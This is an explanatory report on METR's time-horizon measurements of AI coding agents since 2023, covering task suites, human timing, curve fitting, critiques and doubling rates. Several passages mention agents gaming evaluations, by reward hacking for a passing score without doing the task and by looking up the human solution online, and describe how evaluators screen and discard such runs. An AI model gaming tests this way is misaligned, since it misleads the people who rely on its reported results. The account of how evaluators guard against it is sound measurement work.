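# AI performance on hour-long software engineering tasks since 2023, and what it says about the automation of programming

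## What an hour-long programming task is and how an AI agent attempts one

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Since 2023, AI systems have become able to do a growing share of it with little help. These systems run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text, including computer code, by training on very large amounts of it. A language model alone can only produce text, so developers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. In early 2023, the best agents could finish programming tasks that take a person a few minutes. Today's best agents can finish many that take hours and some that take days.

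### What software engineers do

Writing code takes up only a small part of a software engineer's week. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft about how they spend their time. According to a summary by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, meetings and other communication took 12% of the week, coding 11%, debugging (finding and fixing faults) 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The survey covered sixteen activities in all, and the others took up the rest of the week.

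Microsoft's estimates for developers across the industry are somewhat higher, at roughly 15% of the day on new code and 25–30% including testing and debugging. Much of the rest goes to maintaining existing systems, compliance, planning documents and meetings. Such estimates are rough and depend on how activities are separated. Stack Overflow (2025), which runs a large annual survey of programmers, found that writing code takes more time than any other coding-related task. That is compatible with these estimates, because writing code can take more time than any other such task and still leave most of the week for other things.

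Coding usually follows a routine, and many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) copy it. A project keeps its code in a *repository*, a shared store that also holds every earlier version. Someone files an *issue*, a written report of a bug or a wanted feature. A programmer makes the change in a separate copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add that change to the project. The project's *test suite* then runs. It is a collection of small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads the change and may ask for corrections. If satisfied, the maintainer *merges* the pull request, which makes the change part of the project.

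### One task from start to finish

For its *Research Update* (2025), the non-profit Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) gave an agent 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had resolved all of them, taking between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR does not report a separate time for the issue described here, which comes from stdlib, a JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code.

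The issue requests a function that extracts the part of a text between two positions. JavaScript already has such a function, but it counts units of storage, which do not always match the characters a reader sees. An emoji of a family of four looks like one character, but the computer stores it as four emoji of people joined by three invisible characters, and the built-in function can cut through the middle of it. The new function had to count visible characters, which programmers call grapheme clusters. The instructions are a few lines that give the function's name, its three inputs, the point about emoji, and a link to a related module in the library. The agent also received the whole repository as it stood before the human programmer's change, with the necessary software already installed.

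The human programmer's core solution is about forty lines long. It first counts the visible characters, using an existing library function. It converts negative positions, which count from the end of the text, and returns an empty text if the requested range contains nothing. Then it goes through the text one visible character at a time and keeps those inside the range. This was the smaller part of the job, because the pull request also needed a good deal of code around the function, including 26 tests. In one test, the text consists of three emoji (a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand), and the function must return only the pizza.

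The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025 and has since replaced with much stronger ones. An agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop. METR used a basic scaffold, with tools for viewing, searching and editing files and for running Python code and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

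*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop works. The model writes out some reasoning and then a single command, such as a search for every file that mentions grapheme clusters. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the output or error message, which the model considers when writing the next command. The cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit.

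Limits matter because the whole conversation so far goes back into the model at every step, so the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the setup behind *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of test results from the research institute Epoch AI, the scaffold shows the model how much of its budget is left after each turn. The budget is large enough that Epoch AI has seen models exhaust it only in odd cases, such as when a model gets stuck repeating itself.

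METR's prompt for the stdlib issue told the agent to work in roughly this order:

1. Search the repository for anything that clears up the request.
2. Create a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and write the solution there.
3. Test the solution and run the project's automatic style checks.
4. Open a pull request, with evidence that the change works and testing instructions for a reviewer who does not know the project well.
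5. Download the resulting change, compare it with what was intended, and keep working if the two differ.
6. Submit the address of the pull request.

The agent's function, unlike the human one, first listed all the boundaries between visible characters and then cut the text at the two it needed. The agent's code was about twice as long, partly because the agent overlooked the library's existing counting function and added unnecessary input checks.

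METR ran the human programmer's 26 tests on the agent's code. The agent had not seen the tests, so it could not have written code merely to satisfy them. Its function passed, which a benchmark would record as a success, and METR judged it functionally identical to the programmer's. The agent's *pass rate*, the share of tasks or attempts scored as solved, was 38% over the 18 issues, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

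METR's staff also read the pull request as a reviewer would. Although the task counted as solved, they found too few tests, documentation below the project's standard, formatting errors and needlessly long code. They estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. This is their own rough judgement, since the project's maintainers did not review the agent's work.

Other benchmarks score attempts differently. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real software issues, uses two groups of tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The first group failed because of the bug and must now pass. The second group passed before and must still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something else.

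Evaluators also have to guard against agents looking up the answer. METR discarded several runs in which the agent found the human programmer's solution online. Epoch AI avoids this by cutting off network access and deleting the part of the repository's history that contains the solution.

Kwa and colleagues used many tasks that people had written for the purpose rather than taken from issues. Each consists of instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. One task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of thirty times the original speed, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip while keeping all its functions. Kwa and colleagues consider tasks of about an hour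 to be where the work begins to resemble small paid projects, and eight-hour tasks to be valuable pieces of software work.

### Why task length means human time

The 56 minutes and the eight hours are *human time*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task, or how long researchers estimate one would take. Human time puts very different tasks on one scale, which can cover both weak and strong models. An hour of professional work is also easier to picture than a 70% pass rate, which means little to someone who does not know the benchmark and cannot be compared with 70% on another. METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, is the human time of tasks that researchers predict an agent will complete at a stated rate, usually half the time.

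METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take a five-hour horizon to mean that the agent can work by itself for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they need to look up less. A lead author on the original paper, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of consecutive human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

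An agent's running time can be far shorter than its time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed stretches of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. At the time, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, at nearly five hours. The figures are compatible because the running times come from everyday use, where people interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions, while the time horizon is based on how long a job takes a human and is measured in tests where nobody intervenes.

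METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, but some readers have treated its numbers as a forecast of job losses. The article also reports that some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a few issues from one of METR's own repositories. In one, a plotting script was crashing because of a missing file or folder. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor, also a skilled professional, needed 81 minutes. Both fixes got full marks. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractor's time, because most of its timings come from people new to the code. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor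 could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may well be much faster, so an agent that can do "two-hour tasks" may be saving that person a good deal less than two hours.

A long task also can't be a collection of short, separate ones. METR gives the example of a thousand math problems that take an hour each, which it treats as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR wants each of its tasks to be a connected piece of work that is hard to divide this way. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent can be very good at each step and still fail the task because it loses track of what it has learned or builds on an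 early mistake.

### Where models stood in early 2023

In early 2023 a programmer could describe a short function to a chatbot and often get working code back, but the programmer usually put the code into the project, ran it, and reported any errors to the chatbot. Models could rarely complete a whole project alone. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, puts the best model of November 2022 at tasks of about 30 seconds, such as answering a multiple-choice question. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later estimated that this first version had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. Lack of programming knowledge was only part of the problem. In 12 of the 31 failed attempts that Kwa and colleagues reviewed from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating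 an action that had already failed. In another 8, it gave up midway or submitted an answer without checking it.

How much has success on long, connected tasks risen from that starting point, and what can we conclude from the rise about the automation of programming?

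## How tasks are timed and scores turned into a time horizon

To work out a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times. The horizon is a point on that curve, so it is an estimate rather than a count like a pass rate. Its reliability depends on the tasks, the timing and the shape of the curve.

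### Where the tasks come from

The tasks come from three collections. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Its easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take a minute or two, and its longest take about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones, and they expect people with a few years' experience in the right field to complete most of them.

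RE-Bench is a small set of machine learning research problems. One task is to recover as much as possible of a language model's performance after the table it uses to turn words into numbers has been scrambled. A better score is nearly always possible on these problems, so METR gave people eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours. METR counts every RE-Bench task as an eight-hour task by definition.

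The third collection, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), has 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password (the answer is "credentials.txt"). Others are to fill in a missing word of code or decide which team in a company should look into an alert. METR needed such easy questions to measure old models like GPT-3, which scored zero on everything in the other two collections. Its staff wrote the questions before testing any model on them, so they could not favour ones that models found easy or hard.

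The original 2025 study used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and fixed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. Of the 228 tasks, 157 come from HCAST. Most of the tasks are secret, to keep them out of models' training data.

Automatic scoring makes results consistent and cheap to produce, but it limits the kinds of task the suite can include. None of the tasks involves working with other people or agents, and a single mistake ruins the attempt in very few of them.

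### Timing the people

METR calls the people it times *baseliners*. For HCAST and RE-Bench, they are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST tasks, they earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners. This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, so METR timed its own employees on SWAA in a web application that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer.

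A task's human time is the *geometric mean* of the times of people's successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits this kind of data because people are about as likely to take twice as long as usual on a task as half as long. Kwa and colleagues found that it also predicts models' success better. Using ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer, according to METR.

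The human time for a task is based only on successful attempts. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the rest because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI agent. Some lacked the right expertise, some seem to have been bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme made it sensible to give up early on a hard task and start another. But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, since some of those who gave up would have needed a long time to finish. The bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

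Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the baseliners and got a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR was paying these people to spend up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that AI models overtook skilled professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, for the same reasons they excluded the failures. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a two-hour horizon is as good as a professional who has two hours.

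When nobody has finished a task, or even tried it, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% of the 228-task suite. Estimates are more common among long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

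Measured and estimated task lengths are both noisy. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) compared different people's successful attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. So a task estimated at eight hours might really take two hours or 32.

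Because the time estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest labels are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so they probably take less time than labeled. But leaving out failed attempts makes the labels too short. Nobody has established which error is larger.

### Fitting the curve

The original study ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, and METR now runs each agent six times. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with graded scores, the agent must reach a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST, this is the same target that METR set for the human baseliners. Before fitting anything, METR searches the runs for *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores.

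METR then assumes that the chance of success falls with human time along an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, and h and b are two numbers that describe the model. If t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

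In the formula, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, e^(−b). Going from one minute to two therefore reduces a model's odds by the same proportion as going from four hours to eight. The formula uses logarithms to keep this proportion constant, which lets a single curve cover tasks from one second to 30 hours but is also a strong assumption about what makes tasks hard.

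The idea comes from *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods for exams. These methods estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from which questions each student got right. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take, and estimates only each model's ability. It can therefore express ability in minutes or hours, and one model's results do not affect another's horizon.

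Some tasks are near copies of each other. In one HCAST family, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make a small one is more likely to manage the next size up. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

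METR calculates confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which builds thousands of new data sets by resampling the real one. For each data set, METR draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way. It fits the curve again to each data set, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had collected other tasks of the same general kind. It does not include errors in the human times.

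These intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double. Part of the error is common to all models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than any single horizon. Even so, METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### A worked example

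For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR first published a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong. The curve has only two unknowns, so these two points determine all of it.

The 50% figure gives h directly. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The step from 25 to 137 minutes multiplies the length by 5.48, which is 2.45 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives b, about 0.565. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. The rest of the curve follows:

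| Human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon can be expected to finish about a quarter of the tasks in the suite that take a person eight hours, and to fail one in seven of those that take 15 minutes.

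The point on the curve that matters depends on the use. If failures do little harm and are easy to notice, an even chance of saving two hours of work may be worth taking. Someone who wants to delegate work and barely check the result needs a much higher success rate. METR mentions tasks that are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both grew at about the same rate.

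The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately, and results at one end shift the curve at the other. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR recalculated the horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

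The formula leaves almost no room for failure on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and falls below 50% at a longer task length. METR tried about ten other curves on the same model. Among the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), estimated that the 80% horizons were off by a factor of ten.

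The same calculation would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish figures at that level. METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Why a two-hour task is not a coin flip

A 50% success rate at two hours covers a mix of tasks that the model always solves, tasks that it never solves, and tasks that it solves only some of the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

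If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each run, it would fail all six runs on only about one task in 64, so luck cannot explain why it always failed on a third of the tasks. Across models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all passes or all failures), compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were independent and the fitted curves were right.

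Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which task the agent faces, so trying again helps less than the 50% figure suggests. A second attempt is useful mainly on tasks the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. But a programmer who learns which kinds of tasks an agent can do may get a success rate well above 50% on the two-hour tasks they choose to give it.

Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI. A model can find one two-hour task trivial and another impossible. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen.

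### Whose two hours?

METR's human times are mostly *low-context* times, from people new to the code, rather than *high-context* times, from people who already know the project. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on several issues, including the crashing plotting script. On the four issues that both contractors and maintainers worked on, the contractors took about five to 18 times as long.

Kwa and colleagues then gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and had the maintainers grade the results by hand. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. One issue, which required simple comments in ten Python files, took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor 93. None of the models managed it in some 30 attempts. Even o1 had a horizon of only about 39 minutes, so these failures would be normal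 for a 93-minute task but strange for a five-minute one.

People and models were slow or unsuccessful for different reasons, though. The contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools that the project used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble finding their way around a large codebase.

If the same ratios held for all tasks, a two-hour task would take somebody who knows the code only 7 to 24 minutes. The real gap on METR's suite is probably smaller, because METR designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas these issues came from ordinary work. The ratios are also based on only four issues. On the other hand, the baseliners are probably better programmers than average, which makes the measured times shorter than an average programmer would need.

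The choice of reference person can even change how fast AI seems to be improving. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its own baseliners try four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The labels were about right for the two tasks of one to four hours that METR checked.

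The SWE-bench time labels are too short mainly for the easy tasks, so they lower the horizons of weak models most. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 has a horizon of 1.2 minutes by these labels and 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks. For o1, the figures are 51 and 39 minutes. The gap between the two models is much larger with the SWE-bench labels, which makes progress look faster.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

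METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a *spline*, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. In the more elaborate of their two versions, they also used the record of which models solved each task to estimate how hard it is for AI, then compared this difficulty with the human time.

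Difficulty rises steadily with task length across most of the range, but it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a typical 25-minute task is barely harder than a typical three-minute one. Growth in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

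Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend was real by fitting the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement comes mostly from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For several of them, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly identical.

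How METR timed the short tasks may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might then involve only a few minutes of programming, and the time people took would be a poor guide to its difficulty.

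Models have still improved quickly, and Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also scored each model's general ability without converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models well, but its labels in minutes are less reliable, at least for models with horizons between two and 30 minutes.

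### What happens if the human times are wrong?

The bootstrap treats every human time as exact, although some rest on a single attempt or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong analysis from 29 November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, a modest increase given how wide they already were.

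A systematic error would distort the horizons more. If METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than the people we want to compare AI with, by about as much as baseliners typically differ from each other, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind a published horizon of two hours could then be anywhere between about one hour and four and a half hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

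The doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because it depends only on the ratios between old and new models' horizons. If all human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and those ratios stay the same.

Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the short ones. The public data cannot rule this out. Most of the long tasks also have estimated rather than measured times, and one of METR's researchers has raised the concern that consistently guessing too high or too low would make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

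METR also tried to correct for noise in the human times, which lowered the horizons, whereas correcting for failed attempts had raised them. It added more and more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate what they would be with no error. The corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 25–40% lower, though the method is rough and METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5. Together, these tests suggest that the horizons are accurate to within a factor of two or three, and that the growth over several years, which is far larger, is real.

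### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

To locate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of shorter and longer tasks. The 1.1 suite has hardly any tasks long enough for the best models of 2026. None is over 30 hours, and the times for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more are estimates. Once a model passes most of the suite, its horizon depends largely on how the formula extends the curve into a range with almost no data.

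Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and thought it very hard to tell models apart at this level.

A few tasks could also change the result substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR considers the high scores legitimate and thinks the drop mainly shows how much the horizon depends on a small number of tasks.

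In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The suite could show that models above that level were very strong, and their horizons may well have been long, but it could not distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

Adding more long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But timing long tasks takes a lot of human work. Having four people do each of a hundred 30-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, nearly five times all the human working time in the original study, and many of those attempts would fail.

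METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new long tasks are again estimates.

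## How the measured time horizon has grown since 2023

METR released its first time-horizon figures in March 2025. The best model it had tested by then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, and Kwa and colleagues found that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought growth might have sped up since 2024. METR has revised the series twice since then, with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 and a set of much longer tasks in November. The 1.1 figures cover most of the period since GPT-4:

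| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 37 s |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | 34 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min | 10 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | 32 min |
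| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | unreliable above 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its curve fits. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. This penalty tends to flatten the curve, and if a model passes most of the suite, a flatter curve usually crosses 50% at a longer task length. The rows for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview date from after the correction. The earlier rows show the values and intervals METR published in January.

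Growth was uneven. The record hardly moved for a year after GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of only about four minutes. The horizon then rose to 6 minutes with GPT-4o in May, 11 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, 19 with o1-preview in September and 38 with o1 in December. It grew almost tenfold in those nine months and another eightfold in the next eleven.

The 2024 part of this climb is less impressive than it looks, because it lies mostly between three and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian showed that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. The time horizon rose from 38 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.3 months.

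The intervals of neighbouring models overlap so much that some of the differences between them could be noise. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, could both have a horizon of eight hours. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, however, are far apart.

Most new models don't set a record. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from March 2026, had horizons of 5 hours 42 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes, about half that of Opus 4.6 a month earlier. METR also skips some releases for lack of staff time, and its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon. So the series follows the best model METR has measured, and better ones may exist.

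Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about 300-fold and the 50% horizon at least 270-fold. Over shorter periods, the two have sometimes grown at different rates. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon only doubled. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% horizon, an hour and a half, was longer than Opus 4.6's. Someone who needs fairly dependable results would therefore have seen less progress in the winter of 2025–26 than the headline figures suggest, though 80% horizons are sensitive to the shape of the curve.

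### How fast is it doubling?

The January release gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. METR also calculated each of them with the old tasks:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, 1.1 tasks | Growth per year, 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

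A doubling time of 89 days rather than 131 means 17-fold growth over a year rather than sevenfold.

A simple calculation roughly checks the middle figure, 131 days. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings. The two models came out 986 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 151 days on average. METR's figure is lower because it comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the record-setting models' horizons, while this calculation uses only the first and last models.

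No model clearly beat GPT-4 on this measure for more than a year. The best-fitting line passes close to the weak results of early 2024 and the strong ones of 2025, so it is steep and starts well below GPT-4. An ordinary least-squares line through the twelve models that set a record between March 2023 and November 2025 rises from about one minute to about four and a quarter hours, a doubling time of 126 days. METR counts eleven such models and uses unrounded values, which may explain the remaining difference.

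In the same calculation, only two of the twelve models date from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, and leaving them out shortens the doubling time from 126 days to 95. Much of the difference between METR's 131 and 89 days therefore comes from starting the trend in 2024, just as the standstill after GPT-4 was ending. The 89-day figure describes the recent growth well, but using it for a long forecast would be risky because it assumes no more standstills.

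For much of 2025, it was unclear whether growth had sped up. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) He had thought there were fairly strong arguments that very fast progress would bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter hours on the old tasks. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. Three months later, Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's figure on those tasks.

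METR says that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a definite date. That test used models released up to March 2025, so it cannot rule out that growth has since become faster than exponential. METR also sees no sign of growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data give very little indication of where a ceiling might be.

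### How much of the speed-up comes from new tasks?

On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days for the trend since 2019 to 109 days for the trend since 2024. New tasks cannot have caused that drop, so it reflects the models (and the choice of starting year). Switching to the new tasks shortens the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by about a fifth each, which makes the measured growth rates about a quarter higher.

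All 73 tasks that METR added were HCAST tasks that had missed the original study and passed its quality checks later. METR also dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, changing the task definition, the human time or both. On the new suite, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of o3 rose by 29%, GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes when METR first published it and is now 214 minutes, although the model has not changed.

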